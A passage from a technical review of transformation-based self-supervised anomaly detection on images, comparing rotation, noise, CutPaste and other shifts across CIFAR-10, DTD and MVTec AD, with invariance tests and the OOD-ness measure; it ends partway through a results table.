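To test this, Pal and colleagues added rotated copies of every image to the training data and trained a network on the usual four-way rotation task using the enlarged set. They then froze the network and trained a classifier on its features to recognise the ordinary classes, such as bird and truck. They did the same with photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

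| Orientations already in the data | Rotation task, CIFAR-10 | Class recognition, CIFAR-10 | Class recognition, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 92.0 | 88.5 | 90.1 |
| 0°, 90° | 46.9 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| 0°, 90°, 180° | 33.9 | 87.9 | 89.3 |
| All four | 25.0 | 10.0 | 7.8 |

The collapse in the last row supports the hypothesis, but the rows above it don't fit Pal and colleagues' proposed formula, in which usefulness is inversely proportional to the number of transformations the task and the data share. When they added the 90° copies, rotation accuracy halved but the features remained as good as before.

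A likely reason is that the network still had something to learn. With 0° and 90° copies in the data, a picture that appears upside down is either an upright one turned by 180° or a sideways one turned by 90°. The network can't distinguish these cases, but it has to recognise that the picture is upside down to narrow the answer to 90° or 180°. With all four orientations in the data, every answer is equally likely for every picture, so the label carries no information. This explanation also fits the results for translation, which, unlike rotation, doesn't return an image to its starting position when repeated. When Pal and colleagues added all five image positions used in a translation task to CIFAR-10, class recognition fell only from 85.1% to 79.3%.

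Low accuracy on the transformation task therefore doesn't prove that the features are poor. The experiment also measured how well the features distinguish known classes, which is a different task from detecting outliers.

### Rotation accuracy and outlier detection on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained rotation classifiers on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and compared each classifier's rotation accuracy with its AUROC for detecting the other nine classes as outliers. The correlation was above 0.9 across the ten classifiers, and also within each class when they measured both quantities every five epochs (passes through the training data).

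The next table lists the share r of images hand-labelled as rotation-agnostic, the best rotation accuracy possible at that share (1 − 0.75r), and the AUROC of two detectors trained with rotations. All figures are percentages.

| Class | Rotation-agnostic images | Best rotation accuracy | AUROC, rotation prediction | AUROC, CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 15.3 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 89.9 |
| Car | 0.9 | 99.3 | 94.3 | 99.1 |
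| Bird | 17.0 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Cat | 18.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Deer | 7.8 | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Dog | 8.5 | 93.6 | 89.0 | 93.2 |
| Frog | 14.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 95.1 |
| Horse | 2.5 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| Ship | 2.5 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| Truck | 2.9 | 97.8 | 89.7 | 95.5 |
| Mean | 9.1 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 94.3 |

Classes with a larger share of rotation-agnostic images tend to be harder. Across the ten classes, the correlation between this share and the AUROC is −0.83 for rotation prediction and −0.84 for CSI. But the share leaves a lot unexplained. Aeroplanes and frogs have almost the same share, but the AUROC of rotation prediction is more than ten points higher on frogs.

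Ten classes are also a small sample. If the classes were independent, a measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98, but they aren't, because each class serves as an outlier for the other nine. The correlation within each class is even weaker evidence, because any two abilities that improve during training will be correlated.

Another problem is that some classes are harder for every detector. Lunardi and colleagues trained detectors on outside photographs, with no rotated images. The correlation between those results and the same shares is still about −0.7 for both NT-Xent and FIRM, and cats are again the hardest class. Much of the pattern would therefore probably remain without rotation. Cats in odd postures may simply be difficult to recognise as cats.

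Comparing images within a class avoids some of this. Wang and colleagues split the test images of six classes by whether they were rotation-agnostic and ran CSI on each group. For aeroplanes, the AUROC was 73.1% on rotation-agnostic images and 93.2% on the others. For cats, it was 79.4% and 90.8%, and the means over the six classes were 86.4% and 94.7%. Rotation-agnostic images often show distant objects, which could make them harder for other reasons. But when they estimated which rotated images were still normal and stopped treating those as outliers, the AUROC for rotation-agnostic aeroplanes rose to 84.2%, which suggests that the wrong labels were partly responsible for the lower AUROC.

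These results suggest that rotation is likely to help less on classes of photographs where rotation accuracy is low. They don't show that the most recognisable transformation is the best shift, because Wang and colleagues kept the transformation fixed and varied the class. A network could recognise noise or a compression artefact more easily than any rotation and still learn little about content from doing so.

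### Looking at samples and training a classifier

The simplest check is to mix original images with transformed copies, at the detector's resolution and crop size, and ask someone to pick out the copies. The share that the person can't decide about is an estimate of r. With 200 images and a true share of 15%, the estimate will usually be within five percentage points. People can miss faint noise or compression traces, but they are good at judging whether an upside-down panel or leaf looks wrong.

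The next step is to train a classifier on the transformation and measure its accuracy on held-out images. All copies of a photograph should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise the network can memorise the photograph's orientation during training and use it to classify the test copies.

Originals and transformed copies should also go through the same resizing and compression, so that the network can't identify the copies by their processing. If slightly blurring both groups makes accuracy collapse, the network was probably relying on fine detail. Heat maps like those of Lin and colleagues can then show which parts of the image it uses.

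Near-chance accuracy at recognising the transformation in new images is a strong reason to reject the shift, provided the network can recognise the transformation in some other dataset. High accuracy shows only that the transformation changes the images in a way the network can detect.

### Statistical tests of symmetry

A classifier can also formally test whether two samples come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy on n test examples is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

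Small test sets easily miss real differences. A classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would pass the significance threshold about 94% of the time with 1,000 test images but only about 41% of the time with 200, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test. They also suggest looking at the predicted probability for each test example. For rotation, images with probabilities near one half may be rotation-agnostic.

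Lawrence and colleagues adapted this test to symmetry. They randomly split the dataset into two halves, apply a random member of the group to each image in one half, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. If the dataset is invariant, the network's accuracy is 50%. For the four rotations, the maximum is 87.5% because a quarter of the "transformed" images are turned by 0°. The network reached 86.9% on handwritten digits, so nearly all of them have a definite upright orientation. Leaving out the 0° turn would raise the maximum to 100%.

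The result can depend on how much of each object the network is given. Lawrence and colleagues also tested ModelNet40, a collection of 3D object models stored as sets of points. The network recognised random rotations with 96.6% accuracy when given all 1,024 points of an object, but with 55.6% accuracy when given only ten neighbouring points. A small patch of an upright photograph may similarly have no visible orientation, so a detector that works on patches needs a test on patches. One-class detectors need a separate test for each class.

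A transformation may still be suitable as a positive one even if the dataset is not invariant to it. On ModelNet40, training an ordinary classifier on rotated copies lowered its accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%. But on QM9, a collection of small molecules where the network could recognise rotations with 98.3% accuracy, the same kind of training helped or did little harm for nearly all the properties Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict.

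Kernel tests avoid training a classifier. A kernel K(x, y) measures the similarity of two images. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, measure the difference between a dataset and its version transformed by g as

2E[K(x, x′)] − 2E[K(x, g(x′))],

where E is the average over independent pairs of images x and x′. This is positive if two originals are more similar on average than an original and a transformed image, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. They also show that one needn't test every transformation in a group. If a 90° turn leaves the distribution unchanged, so do turns of 180° and 270°, which are repetitions of it. The converse fails, as vertical stripes show, so a dataset that fails at 90° may still be invariant to 180°.

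Chiu and Bloem-Reddy judge whether a measured difference could be due to chance by applying a fresh random transformation to every image and repeating this many times. If the data are invariant, each of these artificial datasets is as probable as the real one. The p-value is calculated from the number of artificial datasets with a difference at least as large as the real dataset's, and it is exact even for small samples. A kernel is hard to choose for photographs, because images with similar raw pixels can have very different content. Lawrence and colleagues preferred a classifier partly for this reason.

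Newer work covers larger or less well specified groups. For a group such as all rotation angles, Soleymani and colleagues proved that the largest difference over the group is at most four times the average, so a test can sample angles at random. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extended this approach to several other measures of difference, with finite-sample guarantees on the probability of missing an asymmetry. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) covers mirror symmetry about an axis estimated from the data.

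When choosing a shift, the size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 51% is enough to reject exact invariance. But if a good classifier recognises a transformation only 51% of the time, most of the surrogate outliers made with that transformation would still have the wrong label.

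## How rotation, noise and other shifts perform on natural images and textures

The invariance check can rule out a shift, but it usually leaves several candidates, and some help much more than others. In tests by Tack and colleagues, rotation was the best of six shifts on small photographs of objects. On textures, rotation made detection worse than using no shift, while Gaussian noise made detection much better.

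### What each shift changes and keeps

The table describes nine common shifts. The last column lists images that each shift changes little, so the shifted versions make poor surrogate outliers.

| Shift | What it does | What it keeps | Where it changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90°, 180° or 270° | Colours, edges, how parts fit together | Many textures, views from above |
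| Patch permutation | Cuts the image into equal parts and shuffles them | The content of each part | Uniform surfaces, apart from the seams |
| Jigsaw | Shuffles tiles and asks the network for their order | The content of each tile | Repeating patterns |
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random value to every pixel | Layout and large shapes | Images that already have heavy grain |
| Speckle | Multiplies every pixel by a random factor near 1 | Layout, and black areas exactly | Dark images |
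| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its surroundings | Layout and broad areas of colour | Smooth or unfocused images |
| Cutout | Paints over a random rectangle | Everything outside the rectangle | Images with large blank areas |
| Sobel filtering | Replaces brightness with edge strength | Outlines | Images made up of outlines |
| Colour inversion | Replaces each value v with 1 − v | Outlines and positions | Patterns equally common as negatives, such as chequerboards |

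Rotation, permutation and jigsaw only move pixels around. A photo of an aeroplane has the same amount of blue and white when it is turned upside down, so a network can't recognise the change from the overall mix of colours. Rotation leaves the wings attached to the fuselage, whereas permutation may put the nose and tail in the wrong corners. An image cut into quarters has 24 possible arrangements, including the original. Permutation also leaves seams where parts that weren't neighbours meet, and on a plain fabric these may be the only visible sign of the change.

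*Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared rotation prediction with jigsaw tasks, in which a network learns to identify how an image's tiles have been shuffled. Rotation prediction had the highest average AUROC on ImageNet photographs, but the jigsaw network detected anomalies better on Fashion-MNIST.

The other six shifts change pixel values. Gaussian noise affects light and dark areas equally, while speckle grows with brightness. If the random factor has a standard deviation of 0.2, a pixel at 0.9 typically changes by 0.18 and one at 0.1 by 0.02. Radar and ultrasound images already contain speckle, so adding more only makes it stronger. Blur removes fine detail, which matters more for telling fabrics apart than for recognising an aeroplane. Sobel filtering turns clear sky and smooth tarmac equally black, because neither has edges. Colour inversion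 swaps light and dark but does not change the strength of any edge, so an image and its negative look identical after Sobel filtering.

Researchers also have to choose a strength or size for noise, speckle, blur and Cutout, so a published result for "noise" is a result for one particular noise level.

### Six shifts on photographs of objects

Tack and colleagues tested six of these transformations on one-class CIFAR-10, using each first as a shift and then as a positive transformation. SimCLR without any of them had a mean AUROC of 87.9%. The table gives the results in per cent.

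| Transformation | Used as a shift | Used as a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 94.3 | 76.5 |
| Patch permutation | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Cutout | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Sobel filtering | 88.3 | 85.0 |

All six transformations helped as shifts, but rotation added 6.4 points and permutation 2.8, while the other four each added between 0.4 and 1.4. Rotation and permutation also did by far the most damage as positives, because treating a rotated or scrambled aeroplane as equivalent to the original teaches the network to ignore how an aeroplane is laid out. Blur was harmless as a positive, perhaps because it preserves the objects' outlines.

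A plausible explanation is that recognising a rotation or permutation requires some knowledge of how objects are arranged, whereas a few neighbouring pixels are enough to recognise noise. Rotation may also have an advantage unrelated to image content, because it provides four versions of every image for training and scoring, while a single noise setting provides only two.

Some of the shifts are weak but still score well when combined with SimCLR, because SimCLR is strong by itself. *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that learned only to recognise a transformation, without contrastive learning. On one-class CIFAR-10, rotation prediction reached 91.3% and Cutout prediction 60.2%. Cutout's 88.5% in the table above therefore comes almost entirely from SimCLR.

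Tack and colleagues gained little by combining rotation with other shifts. Adding noise, blur or permutation raised the AUROC by about 0.3 points each time, but required more versions of every image. They kept rotation alone for simplicity.

The ordinary positive transformations mattered more than any of the shifts. Removing random cropping lowered plain SimCLR's score from 87.9% to 55.7%, close to chance. Removing colour changes lowered it to 78.8%, and removing random greyscale conversion lowered it to 78.4%. Using greyscale as a shift instead of a positive gave 88.3%, so greyscale images helped in either role.

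Despite its high average, rotation also does poorly on some pairs of classes. A detector trained on cats reached only 67.0% with dogs as the outliers, and one trained on deer reached 69.0% with horses. Swapping the training and outlier classes can change the result a lot. A detector trained on aeroplanes reached 74.1% with cars as the outliers, but one trained on cars reached 99.3% with aeroplanes. This may be partly because aeroplanes appear at more angles than cars do. The result also fits Yoo and colleagues' finding that training with rotated aeroplanes made a detector worse at catching cars.

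Rotation has also led on photographs in work other than CSI. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2021) compared seven transformations in networks trained on many classes at once. Rotation was the most effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, but among the least effective on CIFAR-100.

### Textures as training data

For their texture test, Tack and colleagues trained on DTD and used pictures of fabrics, a set they call Textile, as the outliers. Plain SimCLR had an AUROC of 70.3%, compared with 65.9% for CSI with rotation and 80.1% for CSI with Gaussian noise.

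The invariance argument predicts the drop with rotation, since plain SimCLR could barely distinguish the rotated textures from the originals. Noise, however, changes a texture's fine grain, which is much of what identifies a surface. A network that has learned how smooth or regular normal surfaces are at small scale may detect that a fabric has a different grain. Tack and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the result could have other causes.

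One possible cause is the outliers, which come from the University of Freiburg's *TILDA Textile Texture-Database* (1996). Its 3,200 greyscale pictures show eight kinds of fabric, each without faults and with seven types of fault, with 50 pictures of each combination. The photographers moved and rotated the fabric between pictures, so the outliers have no fixed orientation either. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced DTD, which has 5,640 images from the web, labelled with 47 words such as "freckled" and "knitted". A knitted fabric from DTD therefore counts as normal and a fabric from TILDA as an outlier, though they may differ mainly in how they were photographed. Training with noise may have made the detector more sensitive to differences in cameras and image processing, and so to covariate shift.

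Some DTD textures have a direction, including those labelled "banded" and "zigzagged". The whole set is still nearly invariant to rotation, because bands may run across one photograph and down another. Rotation might work well on textures that are always photographed the same way round, such as corrugated sheets in a factory.

The experiment covers one pair of datasets and two shifts, and Tack and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs. Their results for CSI on ImageNet-30 had standard deviations of at most 0.4 points over five runs, so the 14.2-point gap between noise and rotation is unlikely to be chance. The 4.4-point drop from plain SimCLR to rotation is less certain, since DTD is a much smaller training set and results on it could vary more.

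The noise level is also unclear. Tack and colleagues describe the rotations in their supplement but don't give the strength of the noise, and the training commands in their public code all use rotation. A modified copy of the code, on a server of the technical university in Nuremberg, has a default standard deviation of 0.3, but whoever adapted the code may have chosen that value. On a scale from 0 to 1, this noise would be heavy, because its variance of 0.09 is larger than the variance of 0.0625 for a pixel whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25 across the dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to try several levels.

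### Textures as outliers

Rotation fails on DTD when the detector is trained on textures, but a detector trained on photographs of objects is very good at recognising textures as outliers using rotation. The next table gives AUROC in per cent on eight sets of outliers for networks that Tack and colleagues trained on ImageNet-30 without labels.

| Outliers | Rotation prediction | CSI with rotation |
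|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 89.9 | 96.9 |
| Flowers | 87.2 | 94.7 |
| Dogs | 77.2 | 97.1 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 90.5 |
| Food | 72.7 | 89.2 |
| Mixed objects (Caltech-256) | 70.9 | 87.1 |
| Pets | 70.0 | 85.2 |
| Scenes (Places-365) | 52.6 | 78.3 |

Textures, which have no upright direction to predict, are the easiest outliers to detect with rotation prediction, and scenes are the hardest. A street or a landscape has an obvious top and bottom, so the network can probably predict its rotation even though it shows none of the training classes. This doesn't explain the whole order, because food is only the fifth easiest to detect even though people often photograph it from above.

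Those networks have no counterpart without rotation, but Tack and colleagues compared training with and without it on labelled ImageNet-30 data. Supervised contrastive learning without a shift detected DTD texture images with an AUROC of 92.1%. Adding rotation raised this to 93.7%, and averaging the predictions over four orientations of the test image raised it to 97.4%. The averaging helped more on textures than on any of the other seven sets of outliers.

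Mohseni and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10's ten labelled classes and tested how well they detected textures as out-of-distribution. An ordinary classifier reached 87.7%, their rerun of Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation and translation method reached 96.3%, and CSI reached 95.9%. Their own method, which combines several shifts with weights chosen for the dataset, reached 97.6%.

Expecting textures among the outliers is no reason to avoid rotation, but rotation becomes a problem when textures are the normal data.

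### Defects in textures and objects

The normal data in MVTec AD covers five categories of texture and ten of object. The outliers are defective examples of the same categories, such as a cut carpet or a cracked bottle. Li and colleagues used the dataset to compare rotation with CutPaste, a shift they designed for detecting defects. CutPaste cuts a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it back in a random place. The network learns to tell the altered images from the originals.

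Li and colleagues also tested three related shifts. Cutout paints over a rectangle with grey, and "scar" paints a long, thin strip in a random colour. The three-way version of CutPaste trains the network to distinguish normal images, images with a pasted rectangle and images with a pasted thin strip. In every case, the researchers trained a network from scratch, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to its representations of normal images and scored new images by how well they fitted that distribution. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent over five runs.

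| Category | Rotation | Cutout | Scar | CutPaste | CutPaste, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 29.7 | 35.3 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 93.1 |
| Grid | 60.5 | 57.5 | 74.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Leather | 55.2 | 67.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Tile | 70.1 | 71.8 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Wood | 95.8 | 92.0 | 98.9 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| Mean of textures | 62.3 | 64.9 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| Bottle | 95.0 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
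| Cable | 85.3 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
| Capsule | 71.8 | 69.5 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 96.2 |
| Hazelnut | 83.6 | 69.7 | 98.9 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| Metal nut | 72.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 96.8 | 99.3 |
| Pill | 79.2 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| Screw | 35.8 | 17.6 | 11.3 | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| Toothbrush | 99.1 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Transistor | 88.9 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Zipper | 74.3 | 75.7 | 86.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
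| Mean of objects | 78.6 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| Mean of all | 73.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

CutPaste beat rotation by 29.4 points on textures and 11.9 on objects. The gap should be larger on textures if rotation fails because textures look alike at any angle. But this similarity can't be the only problem, because Cutout did almost as badly as rotation on textures, even though a grey rectangle visibly changes a texture. The defects are also small and local, and a pasted patch resembles them more than a rotated image does.

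Li and colleagues suspect that Cutout is too easy to recognise, and they tested this by making the rectangle gradually less obvious. The mean AUROC was 71.3% with a grey rectangle, 73.9% with one in the mean colour, 76.1% with a random colour and 77.8% when they altered only the colours of a patch. It rose to 90.9% with CutPaste, whose patch comes from the image itself. On textures alone, AUROC rose at every step, from 64.9% to 91.7%.

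The invariance argument fits individual categories less well. Wood is the only category on which rotation outscored plain CutPaste, and the 0.9-point difference is within measurement error. The direction of the grain may have helped, but Cutout also reached 92.0% on wood, so its defects may just be easy to find. Rotation scored only 35.8% on screws, which Li and colleagues attribute to the screws lying at different angles in the photographs. This is so far below chance that the detector mostly rated defective screws as more normal than good ones. However, Cutout and scar did even worse on screws, and neither depends on orientation. A fixed orientation doesn't guarantee success either, since rotation reached 99.1% on toothbrushes but only 71.8% on capsules.

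In transistor images, a wrong rotation is itself a defect. *SubspaceAD* (2026) describes a detector that models the features of a few normal images without further training. Adding randomly rotated copies to those images made the detector accept rotated transistors and miss the real rotation defects. Rotation would therefore be a poor positive transformation for this category.

CutPaste loses its advantage on photographs, reaching 69.4% on one-class CIFAR-10 compared with 91.3% for rotation prediction. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) makes the related claim that methods with rigid built-in assumptions overfit MVTec AD. Its method, AutoAugOOD, creates negatives automatically and adjusts the transformations to the dataset.

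Recent work on industrial defects has continued to use local changes. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) generates artificial anomalies separately for textures and objects. For textures it uses only local blurring and local rearrangement, which are blur and permutation from the catalogue above applied to part of the image. This design choice doesn't test whether they beat noise on DTD, and the evidence for that comparison still seems to come from the original experiment.

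### Small training sets as another explanation

MVTec AD has only 60 to 391 training images per category, which makes it hard to train any network from scratch. *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports an AUROC of 63.6% for CSI on MVTec AD and 78.5% on DIOR, a collection of aerial images, and attributes these results to the small training sets. It also reports that a lack of data hurts CSI on the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10, where CSI's AUROC fell from 94.3% to 88.1% with 500 training images and to 81.3% with 200.

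Training set size alone probably doesn't explain the results on MVTec AD and DIOR. DIOR has more training images per class than the 500-image version of CIFAR-10, yet CSI scored almost ten points lower on it. Tack and colleagues list aerial images, along with steel and textiles, as practical examples of data without a fixed orientation. But DIOR differs from CIFAR-10 in many other ways.

Comparing a shift-based detector with one that uses no shift helps to separate the two explanations, because both have the same small training set. *PANDA* (2020) reports results for Deep SVDD, which uses no shift, and for the rotation and translation predictor of Hendrycks and colleagues. The table lists the results in order of training-set size, with AUROC in per cent.

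| Normal data | Training images per class | Deep SVDD | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 64.8 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 67.0 | 80.1 |
| Aerial images (DIOR) | 649 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| MVTec AD | 242 | 77.9 | 65.5 |
| White blood cells | 59 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Birds | 30 | 60.8 | 64.4 |
| Flowers | 10 | 78.1 | 65.9 |

The advantage of predicting transformations shrinks as the training sets get smaller, and on MVTec AD it becomes a deficit of 12.4 points. But the transformation predictor still came out ahead on birds, which usually appear upright, even with only 30 images per class. It fell behind on blood cells, which have no upright orientation under a microscope, and on flowers, which look much the same at any angle when seen from the front. These results suggest that orientation matters as well as the amount of data. The aerial images are a counterexample,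 since the predictor was slightly ahead on them too, though by far less than on CIFAR-10.

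## Ranking candidate shifts with in-distribution data only

All of these comparisons used real outliers to measure how well each shift worked. An engineer who has only normal images can't repeat them but can still estimate which shifts are promising. The simplest measure for this is OOD-ness, from Tack and colleagues.

### Computing OOD-ness

OOD-ness is the AUROC with which a model trained without a shift separates original images from shifted ones. The procedure has five steps:

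1. Train a contrastive model such as SimCLR on the normal images. Leave the candidate out of training altogether, both as a positive transformation and as a shift.
2. Take normal images that the model hasn't seen and make a shifted copy of each.
3. Score the originals and the copies. Tack and colleagues use s_con, the similarity to the nearest training image multiplied by the length of the representation.
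4. Calculate the AUROC, with the originals as the in-distribution data and the copies as the outliers.
5. Reject candidates with values near 50% and rank the rest from highest to lowest.

The originals have to be images the model wasn't trained on. A training image's nearest neighbor in the training set is itself, so it would score high regardless of the shift.

OOD-ness uses the same model to compare every candidate shift, which saves a lot of computation. Tack and colleagues trained each of their models for 1,000 epochs. Comparing six shifts on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 takes ten such runs with OOD-ness, one per class, but sixty if a separate detector is trained with each shift.

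On the DTD textures, rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6% and Gaussian noise had 75.7%. With 1,000 independent images of each kind, an AUROC near 50% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so 50.6% is consistent with data that is invariant to rotation. The ranking also agrees with the results after training, where rotation made detection on textures worse and noise made it better.

An OOD-ness near 50% can mean that the model has learned to ignore the transformation, rather than that the data are invariant to it. SimCLR learns to ignore its positive transformations, which include mirroring and colour changes. Mirrored street signs would therefore probably get an OOD-ness near 50%, although mirrored writing is plainly abnormal. Before rejecting such a candidate, an engineer can train a classifier to recognise the transformation, as in the invariance check. If the classifier succeeds easily,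 it is worth removing the transformation from the positives and measuring OOD-ness again.

It also helps to calculate OOD-ness separately for each angle or setting. On vertical stripes, for example, a 90° turn might score high and a 180° turn near 50%, and an average would hide that only the 90° turn is usable.

### How well OOD-ness predicts the benefit of a shift

The table shows the OOD-ness of six shifts on one-class CIFAR-10 and the AUROC that CSI reached after training with each. Both are percentages reported by Tack and colleagues. Plain SimCLR reached an AUROC of 87.9%.

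| Shift | OOD-ness | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| Patch permutation | 83.8 | 90.7 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 88.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filtering | 69.2 | 88.3 |

The two best shifts have the two highest values, and the worst shift has the lowest. The Pearson correlation between the columns is about 0.76, but with only six points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.97.

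OOD-ness is much less informative about the other four shifts, for which the correlation is only about 0.26. Cutout has a higher OOD-ness than blur and noise but adds only 0.6 points to plain SimCLR, compared with 1.3 for blur and 1.4 for noise. The results for these four shifts span only one point, so there is little difference to predict. An engineer could reasonably use OOD-ness to pick out rotation and permutation here, but not to choose between blur and Cutout.

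OOD-ness values aren't comparable across datasets either. Noise has almost the same OOD-ness on CIFAR-10 as on DTD (74.4% and 75.7%), but training with it improved results by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.8 on DTD. Plain SimCLR was much weaker on DTD, which left more room for improvement. A threshold such as "accept anything above 75%" would therefore not mean the same thing on every dataset.

The six shifts were also a favourable selection. Tack and colleagues chose transformations that earlier work had found unhelpful as positives, and all six helped as shifts. None had an OOD-ness near 50% on CIFAR-10. In their experiments, only rotation on DTD did, so the advice to reject shifts with an OOD-ness near 50% rests on one training result and the theoretical argument about invariance.

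OOD-ness may be equally useful for deciding which transformations not to use as positives. Across the same six transformations, its correlation with the AUROC after training with each as a positive is about −0.78, though this is again computed from only six points.

### Shifts that are easy to detect but teach little

Tack and colleagues recommend the shift that produces the most "OOD-like yet semantically meaningful" images, and describe the ideal surrogate outlier as near the data but not too near. OOD-ness covers only half of this rule, because it measures how unlike the data the shifted images are but not whether they still contain recognisable content.

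For example, a contrastive model would probably separate television static from aeroplanes almost perfectly. Replacing every photograph with static could therefore score higher than rotation, with an OOD-ness near 100%, even though static is poor training material. Adding a black border to every image could have the same effect.

The values for CIFAR-10 also show that OOD-ness depends on which features the contrastive model has learned. Sobel filtering has the lowest OOD-ness of the six candidate shifts, even though it makes a photograph look like a drawing in white lines on black, which a person would never confuse with the original. This may be because SimCLR trains on greyscale and recoloured copies, so its representation relies heavily on outlines, which Sobel filtering keeps.

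Rotation's 85.2% is likewise limited by the model rather than the data. Even for cats, the class with the largest share of rotation-agnostic images, an ideal detector could separate upright from rotated pictures with an AUROC of about 98%. A different contrastive model might therefore give different values and perhaps rank the shifts differently.

Tack and colleagues don't offer a measure of semantic meaning, so that part of the rule requires judgement. A simple check is to show people some shifted images and ask what they depict. An upside-down aeroplane passes because people can still recognise it, whereas an image reduced to static fails. A fabric sample doesn't depict anything in particular, so for textures people can instead be asked whether the weave is visible through the noise.

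### Searching over sets of shifts

*Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2022) automates the choice with a different criterion, the classification loss on held-out normal images. It is the conference version of work first circulated in 2021. The method starts from seven candidates: rotation, translation, Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, Cutout, sharpening and colour distortion.

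A single network learns the ordinary classes and, through separate output layers, up to two tasks for each shift. One task is to recognise which setting of the shift produced an image, such as which of four angles. The other is to recognise the class of the shifted image. The total loss is

L_total = L_main + (1/N) · Σₙ (λₙ · Lₙ + λ′ₙ · L′ₙ),

where L_main is the loss for classifying normal images and N is the number of shifts. For shift n, Lₙ is the loss for recognising the setting and L′ₙ is the loss for recognising the class. The weights λₙ and λ′ₙ determine how much each task counts.

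The two tasks combine the roles that CSI separates. Recognising the angle of a rotated truck makes the network sensitive to rotation, while recognising it as a truck encourages the network to keep features that rotation doesn't change. Mohseni and colleagues present the learned weights on their conference poster as an alternative to dividing transformations into fixed positive and negative sets.

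The method first chooses a set of shifts. Seven candidates give 2⁷ = 128 possible sets, including the empty one. For each set it tries, the method trains a network briefly with all weights equal to 1, then measures L_main on held-out normal images. A Bayesian search uses the results so far to select the next set, so the method doesn't need to try all 128.

The method then learns the weights. After each training step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected L_main on the held-out images, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Mohseni and colleagues tried to choose the shifts this way too, but a few training steps didn't capture a shift's long-term effect.

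### Which shifts the search selected

Before running the search, Mohseni and colleagues trained networks with one or two shifts at a time. In these tests, rotation led on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 but did poorly on CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour distortion were among the best. The search then selected the following sets. Mohseni and colleagues list one weight per shift and one for the main classification task.

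| Training data | Selected shifts, with weights | Weight of main task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Colour distortion 3.3, rotation 2.8, sharpening 2.7 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blur 4.3, sharpening 4.0, translation 3.0, colour distortion 2.3 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet-30 | Noise 5.4, sharpening 4.8, rotation 3.4 | 9.4 |

The search used no outliers, yet it kept rotation for the two datasets where rotation worked well alone and dropped it for CIFAR-100. But the weights don't rank the shifts by usefulness. Rotation was the best single shift on ImageNet-30 but received the smallest weight of the three. On CIFAR-10, colour distortion received the largest weight, although it did worse than rotation when used alone. A weight also depends on how large each loss is and on which other shifts are in the set.

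Invariance can't explain rotation's weakness on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of objects much like those in CIFAR-10. CSI with rotation reached 89.6% on the one-class version of CIFAR-100, well ahead of the older methods that Tack and colleagues tested. The outliers are a more likely reason. Mohseni and colleagues compared the individual shifts using one set of outliers per dataset, and for CIFAR-100 that set was CIFAR-10.

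Their wider comparison supports this explanation. The table gives AUROC in per cent for networks trained on labelled CIFAR-100. "Rotation and translation" is the method of Hendrycks and colleagues. The last column shows results for the selected set without the class-recognition tasks.

| Outliers | Ordinary classifier | Rotation and translation | Selected shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
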